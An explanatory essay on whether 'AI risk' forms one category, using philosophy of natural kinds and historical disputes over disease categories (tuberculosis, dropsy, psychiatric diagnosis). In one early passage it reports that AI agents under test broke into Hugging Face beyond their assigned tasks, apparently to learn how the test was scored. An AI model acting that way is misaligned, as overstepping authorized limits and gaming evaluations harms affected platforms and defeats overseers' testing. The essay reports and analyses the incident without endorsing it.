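# Is AI risk one category or several?

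## What does it mean to call AI risk one category?

"AI risk" usually means the harm that artificial intelligence does, or might do, to people, organisations and societies. Governments write laws about it, companies hire staff to manage it, and researchers publish lists of what it includes. These lists include biased credit scores, forged videos and software that breaks into servers, and some also include human extinction. People who use the phrase rarely say whether they consider these varieties of one thing or separate problems that happen to involve computers. Three recent cases illustrate the range.

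In the United States, the estate of Gene Lokken and several other patients or their heirs are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Both sides summarised the dispute in a joint court filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that the tool compares each patient with earlier patients with similar backgrounds, that the insurer made the estimate the main factor in deciding how much care to pay for, and that its nurses and doctors had to follow it. Healthcare Dive reported when the suit began that staff allegedly refused to pay for care past the predicted date. UnitedHealth answers that physicians made the decisions. The two sides have agreed on no facts, and the court has dismissed five of the seven claims. The case was still open in September 2026, when UnitedHealth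 Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), so how the insurer used the estimate remains unsettled.

One morning in May, a man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. Then she heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help. She followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work the whole time. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a voice-cloning tool may need as little as three seconds of recorded speech.

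In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

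Insurers refused claims, con artists impersonated relatives and intruders broke into servers long before the AI software in these three cases existed. Anyone who groups the cases together therefore has to explain what the new category adds to the old ones.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A *hazard* is a source of possible damage, a *harm* is the damage itself, and a *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. People use "risk" for all three in ordinary speech, which causes some confusion. A voice-cloning tool in a fraudster's hands is a hazard, Del Mastro's loss of $5,400 is a harm, and the risk combines how likely another family is to be defrauded with how much they would lose.

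The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,400 comes to an expected loss of $5.40. Where several harms are possible, one adds up the products:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

A single figure for "AI risk" would be a sum, $\sum_i p_i s_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. The sum only makes sense if all the severities are measured in the same unit, and there is no agreed way to convert three weeks of nursing care and a breached server into a common unit.

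Specialists in natural disasters analyze risk differently, adding two components to the hazard: exposure (who and what could suffer damage) and vulnerability (how easily they would suffer it). *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, borrows this scheme. For an earthquake, the hazard is the tremor, the exposure is the people and buildings in the zone, and the vulnerability depends on such things as building standards and evacuation plans. The scheme is useful in practice because a city can strengthen its buildings even though nobody can stop the tremor.

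The division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability also works well for the cloned voice. The cloning tool is part of the hazard, which companies could reduce. Arshad cites a Consumer Reports test of six cloning products in which four required only a ticked box as proof of the speaker's consent. Exposure extends to anyone whose relatives post videos online. The vulnerability is the human habit of trusting a familiar voice, and a family can reduce it by agreeing on a secret code word, without changing the technology.

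Zanotti and colleagues also use the scheme to explain why very different systems can all count as high-risk. Software that manages road traffic is dangerous because a failure could kill people. A recommendation system may do little damage to any one user but reach tens of millions. A robot in a care home may be a mild hazard to only a few people, but those people are frail. Two systems can therefore get the same risk rating and have nothing else in common, so a shared rating is weak evidence that they are the same kind of thing.

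The probabilities may also be unknown. With a fair die, we know both the possible outcomes and their chances. With a general-purpose model, we may not know either, because people can use it for tasks its developers never planned. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of malware. Once a model can write code, anyone can foresee that somebody will try to make it write malicious code, but it is unclear how to put a probability on this before the model is in wide use. They call this condition "severe uncertainty". Strictly speaking, some of what people call AI risk does not yet meet the definition of risk, because its probability is unknown.

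A lot of writing on AI risk skips these questions. *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)*, the appendix to a literature review of 81 texts, lists the reviewers' exclusion rules. One rule excluded any text that listed risks of AI without at least a minimal discussion of what an AI risk is, because the reviewers would have had to guess what the writers meant.

### Predictive systems, generative models and agents

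The three opening cases involve three kinds of system. A *predictive system*, such as nH Predict or a credit scoring model, outputs a score, class or forecast that a person or institution acts on. A *generative model*, such as a voice cloner, produces text, images, sound or code. An *agent*, such as one of OpenAI's test systems, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually through software tools.

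Companies already appeal to these distinctions in public. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, told reporters that its product is not generative AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on the lawsuit, which concerns how the insurer used a forecast.

The three classes are different kinds of machine for some products, but they nest inside one another in language models, the technology behind chatbots.

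A language model begins as a predictor. Developers cut a vast quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the model a stretch of text, and it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "The doctor discharged her from the", it might put 85% on "hospital" and 4% on "clinic". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to raise the probability of the token that really did come next. Formally, it minimises

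$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The penalty is small when the model gave the true token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one.

To generate text with the model, a short program picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and feeds the longer passage back in. This is called *sampling*. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. Sampling turns the predictor into a generative model without changing its weights.

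A model likewise becomes an agent through the software around it. Another program adds a goal to the text, along with a description of some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the format for calling them. When the model generates a tool call, the program runs it, pastes the result into the text and lets the model continue. This loop repeats until the task is done or time runs out. What such a system can do depends heavily on the loop. In an analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, the commentator Dubach argues that it involved an agent system and not only a model, because tools, permissions, network paths, monitoring and time all shaped what the models could do.

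An insurer could also use the same model to make predictions. It could give the model a patient's file, ask whether the patient will need more than two weeks of nursing care, and read off the probability the model assigns to "yes". If the insurer acts on that number, the model is a predictive system in the full sense, with the same weights that wrote the paragraph and ran the tools.

The nesting has limits. Developers train most current models further after the next-token stage, rewarding good answers or completed tasks, so the final probabilities are no longer plain forecasts of what text comes next. Even a model trained only to predict the next token fits the definition of a predictive system only loosely, because a sampling program acts on its forecasts rather than a person or institution. Predictive systems, generators and agents also don't have to be built on language models. A credit-scoring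 formula doesn't contain one, many image generators start from random noise instead of predicting tokens, and engineers built game-playing agents well before chatbots.

Still, a single set of weights can do all three jobs, so comparing the dangers of the three classes partly means comparing uses of the same model. That model could count as one item to inspect or three, depending on whether an inspector counts models or uses. Some flaws might start in the predictor and affect everything that people build on it. Others might appear only once a model has tools and a goal.

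### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that AI risk is one category could mean any of the following.

- **The causal claim.** The risks share causes, so that an explanation of one helps to explain the others.
- **The research claim.** One field should study them, with common training, methods and journals.
- **The governance claim.** One set of rules, or one regulator, should deal with them.

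The causal, research and governance claims require different evidence. Testing the causal claim means looking at how systems fail and whether the same fix works in more than one place. The research claim depends on whether specialists learn enough from each other to justify grouping them together. The governance claim depends on legal powers, budgets, the problems caused by gaps and overlaps, and whether lawmakers can agree on what counts as AI.

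People often move from one claim to another without arguing for the step, usually from a claim about causes to a claim about governance. Road safety shows why this is a mistake, because there the governance claim holds without the causal one. A road-safety authority may deal with worn brakes, drunk drivers and badly designed junctions. Brakes fail because friction wears down the pads or fluid leaks. Alcohol slows a driver's reactions and impairs judgement. A junction is dangerous because a hedge blocks the view or two streams of traffic meet at a bad angle. These problems share no common mechanism, and a better brake pad does nothing about drinking. It still makes sense to put them under one authority, because they lead to the same harm, appear in the same crash records and draw on the same budget, so somebody has to decide whether to spend the next million on breath tests or roundabouts.

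Harms can also share a cause and still be handled separately. Alcohol contributes to crashes, liver disease and assaults, but countries deal with these through traffic law, health services and criminal courts, and few people consider this a mistake.

Whether AI systems fail for common reasons is a separate question from whether they should have a single regulator, and each needs its own argument.

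There are roughly four positions on the causal claim. The first is that AI risk is a single kind, whose members share some real structure that sets them apart from other technological dangers (philosophers would call it a natural kind). The second is that there are several kinds, perhaps one for each class of system, each with its own causes. The third, a looser view, is that AI risks form a family, in which many members share some causes with others but no cause is common to all. The fourth is that "AI risk" is only a label, useful for naming an office or a budget line but uninformative about causes.

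### Lumping and splitting

To *lump* is to place cases in one broad category, to *split* is to divide them among several narrow ones, and either can be a mistake. Biologists have long half-jokingly called colleagues who recognize few species "lumpers" and those who recognize many "splitters."

Grouping unlike things together can lead people to apply conclusions where they don't hold. The policy institute Chatham House complains that governments treat AI as one technology of boundless promise, and then take success in one area as a sign of success elsewhere. It points out that computers winning at chess and Go doesn't prove that AI will work in safety-critical settings. Its examples of what AI cannot do date from the early days of ChatGPT and are now out of date, but its objection doesn't depend on them. People can make the same mistake about dangers. A legislator alarmed by the Hugging Face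 break-in might demand that every "AI system" run in a sealed environment, which would not help a patient whose insurer relies too heavily on a forecast.

Statistics that lump different scams together also mislead. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). "Distress" calls like the one Del Mastro received account for only a little over $5 million of those losses, or less than 1%, on the figures in SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, though a reader who has just heard about her will probably picture cloned voices. The true figure for these calls is presumably higher, because victims do not always realise that a voice was fake. Still, a government that spent its whole anti-fraud budget on voice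 authentication because of the $893 million would have misunderstood what that total covers.

One response is to divide AI risk into the narrowest possible categories. According to Chatham House, the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law has stopped using the term "AI". Instead of writing about employers who use AI to analyse emotions, its staff now write about software that sellers advertise as able to label emotions from photographs and video. This wording is clearer and shows who is responsible. If it became general policy, however, the descriptions of two products with the same underlying flaw might have no words in common.

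Dividing AI risk badly also leaves gaps between sets of rules. Suppose an insurer uses a language-model agent to handle claims. The agent reads a patient's file, estimates how long the patient will need care, and writes and sends a refusal letter, so the patient loses the care. Rules for scoring tools might not cover the agent because it never reports a score. Rules for synthetic media wouldn't apply because the letter is ordinary, and rules against computer intrusion wouldn't apply because the agent had every permission it needed.

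Research communities can split in this way without anyone deciding that they should. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes tensions between the AI safety and AI ethics communities and four ways people handle them: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Under disengagement or compartmentalised coexistence, researchers on one side could easily miss the other side's findings. Governments also differ in emphasis. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, says the US stresses existential risks from the most advanced models while Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, and that nobody can convince everyone which AI risk is the greatest.

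Wrongly splitting AI risk into several categories is probably harder to notice than wrongly treating it as one. People who wrongly group risks together expect what is true of one to be true of the others, and someone eventually notices when it isn't. If they wrongly separate the risks, they don't make those predictions, so no failed prediction prompts them to reconsider.

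## What makes a group of things a real kind?

The main sign of a good category is that it supports successful predictions about its members. Jade fails this test because dealers sell two different minerals under that name, jadeite and nephrite. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, usually with some iron. A chemist who found a hundred pieces of jadeite to be rich in sodium would be wrong to expect the same of the next piece of "jade", which might be nephrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives jade as an example of something many people might mistake for a *natural kind*, a category that reflects real structure in the world.

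Philosophers call a category *projectable* when people can reasonably expect what they learn about some members to hold for the others. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi 2015) defines this for pairs of properties. P is projectable relative to Q if "x is P" gives legitimate grounds for inferring "x is Q", where x may be an object, an event or a process. A category can therefore be projectable for some properties but not others. We can infer that an emerald is green, but not that it is oval. Even jade is projectable for some purposes. Both minerals are tough enough to carve into thin shapes, so a carver who learns this about one can expect it of the other, even though the chemist's finding about sodium doesn't hold for both.

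Categories also differ in how much people can infer about their members. Gold melts at 1,337 kelvin, has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre at ordinary temperature and pressure, and has many other known properties. Dirt may be sand, oil or soot, which have little in common beyond being unwanted where they are, and that is roughly what "dirt" means. Philosophers have long disagreed about how many shared properties a kind needs. John Stuart Mill thought the number had to be inexhaustible, whereas Charles Sanders Peirce required only one beyond the property that defines the class. By Peirce's standard, "AI risk" would need just one dependable generalisation that doesn't follow from its definition.

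The word "natural" is a little misleading here, since AI systems are artificial. In *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) treats "arbitrary" as the relevant opposite of "natural", which leaves room for kinds of artefact. Thermostats are one example, because they all switch the heating on when a room gets cold, whether they use an electrical sensor or a strip of two metals that bends as it warms.

### Essences, clusters and causes

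*Essentialists* hold that the members of a real kind share an essence, and that this is why gold is projectable and dirt isn't. Khalidi lists the conditions that essentialists usually set for essential properties: they are necessary and sufficient for membership, they belong to the kind in every possible world, they are intrinsic to its members, and they concern microscopic structure. Gold fits these conditions well. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, no other atom is, and much of gold's chemistry depends on that number.

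Living things do not fit essentialism well. Biologists do not believe that each species has its own DNA sequence, and species change over time. A strict essentialist has to conclude that neither tigers nor most of the categories scientists use outside physics and chemistry are natural kinds. Even gold fits imperfectly, because some of its properties depend on the number of neutrons as well as protons, and a single atom has no melting point.

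The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser theory that suits biology better. In his theory, a kind is a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, somewhat as the body keeps its temperature steady. No single property has to be present in every member. *What's my age again?* gives the example of *Canis lupus*, the species that includes wolves and dogs. Its members tend to have long snouts and tails because they have similar ancestry and develop in similar environments, but English bulldogs, which have short snouts, and Pembroke corgis, which lack tails, still belong to the species.

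Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, supports this view with a problem that goes back to John Locke, who called our classes "the workmanship of the understanding". If people drew the boundaries of a substance however they liked, they would have no reason to expect the next sample to share the inner structure of the earlier ones, and so no reason to expect it to behave in the same way. Yet chemists regularly make such predictions successfully. Boyd concludes that useful scientific categories must fit the causal structure of the world. He calls this fit *accommodation*, and on this view it is what makes a kind real.

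The mechanism is the weak point of Boyd's theory. As far as physicists know, nothing inside an electron holds its mass and charge together. One category can also involve several mechanisms. Biologists use "female" and "male" across the animal kingdom, although chromosomes mainly determine sex in humans and temperature often determines it in reptiles. Boyd eventually accepted that some natural kinds are not homeostatic clusters.

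Khalidi keeps the causes but doesn't require a mechanism, and calls a kind a *node in a causal network*. In a diagram with a dot for each property and an arrow from each cause to its effect, a kind is a dot, or a small group of dots, from which many arrows lead in a recurring pattern. For gold, the core properties are the atomic number and any one of the few mass numbers that give a stable nucleus. Colour, density and melting point follow from these when many atoms come together in the right conditions.

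Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, object that people can draw the same network in more than one way. Suppose property $Q_1$ produces effect $P$ whenever either $Q_2$ or $Q_3$ is also present. One person might draw a single dot for

$$Q_1 \text{ and } (Q_2 \text{ or } Q_3)$$

and another might draw two, for "$Q_1$ and $Q_2$" and "$Q_1$ and $Q_3$". Both drawings are accurate, but one shows a single kind and the other shows two. It can also be hard to say which properties are core. Uranium-238 decays into thorium-234, so the thorium's properties all result from something about the uranium. It would be odd to conclude that thorium isn't a kind.

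A theory of kinds may not need causes. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that prediction depends on how stable a cluster of properties is, whatever makes it stable. Slater compares the properties of a kind to a clique of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can guess that the other two are nearby. This account applies equally well to electrons and wolves, and it lets researchers recognise a kind before they understand what makes it stable.

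The drawback of leaving out causes is that a known cluster then gives little guidance about properties nobody has looked for yet. Onishi and Serpico give the example of a young planthopper, a jumping insect, on whose hind legs two biologists found tiny gears that synchronise the jump. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because something so intricate must have a cause, and the others probably share it. Onishi and Serpico argue that without an assumption about causes, there is no reason to expect a new property to belong to the old cluster. Slater could reply that anatomical discoveries about one insect have usually held for the rest of its species, which is some reason to expect the gears in other planthoppers, though a weaker one than knowing the cause.

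Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon also think philosophers have relied too heavily on causes to define real kinds. They point to a scheme that microbiologists use to sort bacteria into stable groups without reference to causal mechanisms. In their view, philosophers should judge whole *classificatory programmes*, each consisting of an aim, rules for sorting and the classes that result. A programme identifies real kinds if its parts fit together, if evidence can test its rules, and if it keeps leading to new results. Khalidi reports that another philosopher, Lemeire, considers the bacterial scheme only convenient and says that even scientists who use it regard it as "arbitrary". If so, Ereshefsky and Reydon may be mistaking convenient groups for real kinds.

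Other categories are defined for their usefulness rather than presented as discoveries. Kendler, Zachar and Craver, in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, describe these as *practical kinds*, whose advocates put off questions about reality. "Weed" would be a practical kind. The word helps a gardener plan a weekend's work, but someone who discovers how bindweed spreads has learned little about thistles. Even when a practical kind is useful for one job, findings about one member may not apply to another.

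### Craver's objection

Boyd's theory seems to provide a rule for when to lump and when to split. Researchers should lump if one mechanism produces the cluster and split if several do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes how philosophers have used this rule to argue for revising the categories of emotion and concept. The rule was attractive because it seemed to base the decision on facts about nature. Boyd had wanted a middle way between essentialism and *conventionalism*, the view that people create kinds by agreeing on where to draw the lines.

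Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that shared mechanisms can't settle on their own which things form a real kind. Human conventions partly determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Whether things share a mechanism depends on how finely we describe it. Described coarsely, nearly all fires share one mechanism, in which fuel combines with oxygen and releases enough heat to keep the reaction going. Described more finely, fires of wood, cooking oil and magnesium are quite different. Water puts out burning wood by cooling it, but in a pan of burning oil it sinks, turns to steam and throws the oil out of the pan. Hot magnesium reacts with water and gives off hydrogen, which also burns. If the description is fine enough, no two fires burn in the same way, and each fire becomes a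 kind with one member. The chemistry is true at every level of detail, but it doesn't determine which level to use.

What counts as part of the mechanism is just as unclear. Suppose an old cable sets fire to a curtain. The mechanism might begin with the curtain igniting, the cable wearing out, or the landlord skipping the inspection. If it begins with the curtain igniting, this fire may be of the same kind as one an arsonist started, but if it includes the cable or the landlord, the two fires are of different kinds.

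Causes and results also don't match one to one. Lightning and a cigarette can start the same kind of grass fire, while one kind of spark can leave a mattress smouldering for hours or blow up a grain silo. Classifying fires by how they start therefore produces different groups from classifying them by how they burn, though both classifications are based on causes.

Counting only the differences that affect how the fire behaves doesn't free us from relying on our own interests. Onishi and Serpico quote Craver's point that any detectable difference in a mechanism has some effect. We can dismiss an effect as too small to matter, but that judgment again depends on our interests. Onishi and Serpico argue that Khalidi's networks have the same problem, because somebody has to decide how much detail to put in the diagram and which background conditions to include.

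A good reply is that people choose the purpose, which sets the level of detail, but the facts then determine the answer. A firefighter choosing an extinguisher needs a description fine enough to predict what water will do. At that level of detail, oil and wood belong in different groups, whatever the firefighter prefers. Onishi and Serpico accept this much themselves, writing that choosing a purpose is up to us but that whether a classification suits the purpose depends on the way the world is.

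The reply also rules out many categories. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson points out that doctors may treat two forms of multiple sclerosis as one disease or two, depending on their purpose, but no purpose will produce a single mechanism that underlies multiple sclerosis and heart disease and nothing else. Most of the freedom that Craver identified is in choosing among nested categories. Categories can also overlap without nesting. Khalidi notes that a honeybee larva belongs with adult honeybees for some purposes and with lobster larvae for others, and both groupings reflect real causes.

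The reply gives up the unqualified question of whether something is a real kind. Magnus, in *Epistemic categories and causal kinds*, holds that "K is a natural kind" is incomplete until it becomes "K is a natural kind for domain D", where a domain is roughly the part of the world under study. This seems right, and it matters for AI because an engineer looking for the fault in a system and a legislator deciding who should pay for the damage have different purposes. They could divide the same incidents differently without either being wrong. But if both made unqualified claims about whether AI risk is one thing, they would be answering different questions.

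People may choose a purpose because it gives them the grouping they want. For example, a company that sells one safety product for every AI system has a reason to prefer coarse descriptions. Naming the purpose first and then checking whether the grouping serves it guards against this.

### When people respond to their category

People, unlike gold, often change when they are classified, and Ian Hacking thought this set categories of people apart. Someone who is given a label may think of themselves differently and so behave differently. Those who apply the label then revise the category to fit the new behaviour, and the revised category affects people again. Hacking called this the *looping effect*, and he called such categories *interactive kinds*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural kinds mentions multiple personality disorder as a case in which belief in the category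 may have helped to create its members.

A category can change as people use it and still pick out something real. Hacking traced the modern idea of child abuse to discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961. What the idea covered changed as lawmakers, social workers and police began to use it, but investigators found actual abused children. In Britain in the 1990s, by contrast, an inquiry into reports of satanic ritual abuse found no evidence to support them. Finding out whether a label applies to anything requires investigating cases, because the label's history doesn't settle the question.

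Hacking concluded that kinds of people are not natural kinds, because their causal powers depend partly on our own acts of classification. Boyd disagrees, arguing that if a social category is important in explanation or prediction, its definition has to follow the causal structure of the world, just as with other kinds. On that view, the loop between a classification and the people it describes is one more set of causes for researchers to study. Boyd's position seems better, but knowledge about a looping category still goes out of date. A bank that publishes what it looks for in a "safe borrower" will soon receive applications from people who have arranged their finances to match, and last year's figures may no longer predict who repays.

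Many AI risks involve people who respond in this way, such as borrowers, fraudsters and staff who work with a scoring tool. AI models may also learn from what people write about AI. A category of AI risk could therefore be real and still need regular revision.

### Can possible events form kinds?

Most of the examples so far have been objects or substances, but a risk concerns something that might happen. The question of whether AI risk is a kind is therefore about possible events.

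Events and processes can be kinds. Khalidi counts ionization, in which an atom gains or loses an electron, as one example and photosynthesis as another. Storms are a more useful comparison because the word covers so much. A hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater, which evaporates, rises and condenses, releasing heat that draws in more moist air from below. Land cuts off the supply of warm water, so forecasters who have watched one hurricane weaken over land can expect the next one to do the same. They can't expect this of a tornado, which forms over land from a thunderstorm and usually lasts minutes. "Storm" is still a sensible term for an insurance policy, but "hurricane" is a much better candidate for a kind.

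A real kind can also include events that are only possible, such as next year's hurricanes, and predicting them is the reason for having the category. But Slater's approach is hard to apply to a type of event that has never occurred, such as human extinction caused by AI, because there are no observed members whose properties could form a cluster. To place such an event in the same kind as today's incidents, one would have to argue that the same causes would produce it. That argument might be sound, but it would rest on a theory about mechanisms rather than a record of cases.

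Sharing a risk rating doesn't make events a kind. Khalidi's reasoning about mass shows why: weighing one kilogram doesn't make a laptop and a pineapple members of a kind, because nothing else about them follows from it. If AI risks form a kind, it will be because the events have similar causes or similar effects. Events can be alike in one of these ways but not the other, as road accidents can.

### What "AI risk" would have to be

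An essentialist would want one property that all AI risks share, that nothing else has, and that explains their other features. "Involves an AI system" meets the first two requirements by definition, but it may explain little. "Involves electricity" defines a group just as well, and that group includes electrocutions, power cuts and house fires. An essentialist would need to show that something about AI systems explains the features of AI risks as the number of protons explains the properties of gold, and it is hard to see what that could be. Failing this test would be little reason to deny that AI risk is a real kind, since species such as tigers fail it too.

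Boyd's theory is less demanding. To form a kind, AI incidents would have to share a loose set of features, with exceptions, and some mechanism would have to keep producing them. One candidate mechanism is developers' use of *proxy objectives*, measurable targets that stand in for what people actually want. If this led to similar failures in credit scores, chatbots and agents, those failures would be a kind in Boyd's sense. That kind might leave out many things that people call AI risks, though, such as voice-cloning scams, in which the tool can work exactly as its developers intended.

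Khalidi's version would allow different mechanisms to produce the same result, as they do in thermostats. The failures could then form one kind even if a credit-scoring formula and a language model had nothing in common internally. They would still need to share some property, or small group of properties, with many further effects that recur from case to case.

Slater's test is mostly statistical. Researchers would record the features of many incidents or systems and check whether having some features makes the others likely. They could do this without knowing why the features occur together, though they would then have less reason to expect the same pattern in a new type of system. Ereshefsky and Reydon would examine the research programme that classifies cases as "AI risks", and ask whether it has testable rules and keeps producing results that narrower programmes miss.

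A practical kind only has to be useful, so "road safety" would qualify. This standard is enough to support the governance claim but not the causal one.

On all of these theories except the last, a real kind should help people learn about one case from another, or at least produce new results. This test can be applied to the cases of nH Predict and Hugging Face. Suppose that knowing about the agents' apparent interest in how their test was scored led an auditor to a fault in a tool for forecasting nursing care that the auditor would otherwise have missed. That would be evidence that the two cases belong to one kind. If it gave the auditor nothing to look for, the cases would be more like jadeite and nephrite.

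## What have disputes over disease categories shown?

Doctors have argued for centuries about whether to group diseases together or split them into separate categories. They often find out who was right, because treatments based on a bad category tend not to work. Two of the old disputes now have clear answers. One led doctors to merge categories, and the other led them to divide a category.

Phthisis, or consumption, was a wasting disease of the lungs whose victims coughed up blood and often died. Scrofula was a swelling of the glands in the neck, common in children and seldom fatal. Some doctors suspected a connection because they saw similar small nodules, or tubercles, in both, but Rudolf Virchow, the most influential pathologist of the period, resisted the idea of a single disease. In 1882 Robert Koch reported finding the same rod-shaped bacterium in diseased lungs and in scrofulous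 glands. He grew it outside the body and injected it into guinea pigs, which developed tuberculosis. Doctors came to classify phthisis and scrofula as two forms of one disease, and the antibiotics that arrived some sixty years later worked on both. But some swollen neck glands that an older doctor would have called scrofula are caused by related bacteria that resist the usual tuberculosis drugs, and surgeons often remove the gland instead.

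Dropsy, by contrast, was a single category that doctors later divided. The word covered any swelling from a build-up of fluid, and doctors regarded it as a disease in its own right. In 1785 the English physician William Withering reported that foxglove relieved many dropsical patients but did nothing for others. In 1827 Richard Bright, of Guy's Hospital in London, described dropsical patients whose urine contained protein, which clotted like egg white when he heated the urine over a candle flame. When these patients died, Bright found that their kidneys were damaged.

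Fluid collects for several reasons. A failing heart lets pressure build up in the veins, which forces fluid into the tissues. Damaged kidneys hold on to salt and leak the protein that keeps water in the blood. A scarred liver makes too little of that protein and obstructs blood flow, so the belly fills with fluid. Foxglove strengthens the heartbeat, so it mainly helped patients whose hearts were failing.

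Modern diuretics reduce the swelling of dropsy by making the body pass more water, whether the fault lies in the heart, the kidneys or the liver. A doctor who had only diuretics might reasonably conclude that dropsy was one disease. Whether a shared treatment is evidence of a single disease therefore depends on whether it works on the cause or only on the result.

### Diagnosis without a known cause

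Psychiatry has had few discoveries like Koch's, and nobody has found a comparable explanation for most mental disorders. One exception is general paresis, a mixture of neurological and mental symptoms that doctors described in 1822 and traced to syphilis early in the twentieth century. Fried (2015), in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, recounts that a German psychiatrist was already complaining in 1912 that this success had led colleagues to expect similar discoveries.

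In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed a way to validate a diagnosis without knowing the cause of the illness. They recommended five kinds of evidence: clinical description, laboratory studies, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of patients' relatives. When they applied the method to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one. Without relying on a known mechanism, they concluded that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

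The method only works if psychiatrists can agree on which disorder each patient has, and in 1970 they often couldn't. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a study of admissions to hospitals in New York and London, which had reported very different proportions of schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness. The researchers re-examined patients in both cities by the same methods and found that the doctors' diagnostic habits had caused the difference. London doctors would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the patients whom New York doctors diagnosed with schizophrenia.

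The American Psychiatric Association dealt with this problem in 1980, in the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM). DSM-III replaced the psychoanalytic theories about causes in earlier editions with lists of symptoms and rules for counting them. To diagnose major depression today, a clinician must find at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, explained the number five by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", as the psychiatrist Aftab recalls in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026).

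Diagnosing by symptom count can put very different patients in the same category. Two people who each have five of the nine symptoms of major depression may share only one. Fried cites a study that found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 people with that diagnosis.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two clinicians agree is a poor measure of agreement. If a disorder is rare and both clinicians seldom diagnose it, they'll agree about most patients even if they pick names out of a hat. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

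$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each clinician makes the diagnosis. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* gives the counts for 60 people who each had two diagnostic interviews. For social anxiety disorder, both interviews produced a "no" for 44 people and a "yes" for 4, and they conflicted for the other 12. Observed agreement was therefore 48 out of 60, or 0.80. One interview found the disorder in 12 people and the other in 8, so chance alone would give

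$$p_e = \frac{12}{60}\cdot\frac{8}{60} + \frac{48}{60}\cdot\frac{52}{60} = 0.72$$

and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.72)/(1 - 0.72)$, or about 0.29. An agreement rate of 80% sounds respectable, but it is less than a third of the way from chance to perfection.

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested its diagnoses at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how well they agreed, using intraclass kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Major neurocognitive disorder, the manual's term for dementia, scored 0.78. Major depressive disorder scored 0.28, ranging from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles. A proposed new diagnosis, mixed anxiety-depressive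 disorder, scored −0.004.

The category may not be entirely responsible for the poor figure for depression. In the DIA-X-5 study, major depression had a kappa of 0.77. That study used a standardised interview and asked about disorders at any time in a person's life, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that some of the disagreement in the field trials came from how clinicians asked their questions. Results also varied by location, with borderline personality disorder scoring 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. A kappa value describes how consistently particular people apply a category to particular cases, rather than a fixed property of the category.

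High agreement also doesn't make a category real. As the report on the field trials points out, clinicians could agree perfectly about who has a fever and still group together patients with unrelated illnesses.

### Valid or merely useful?

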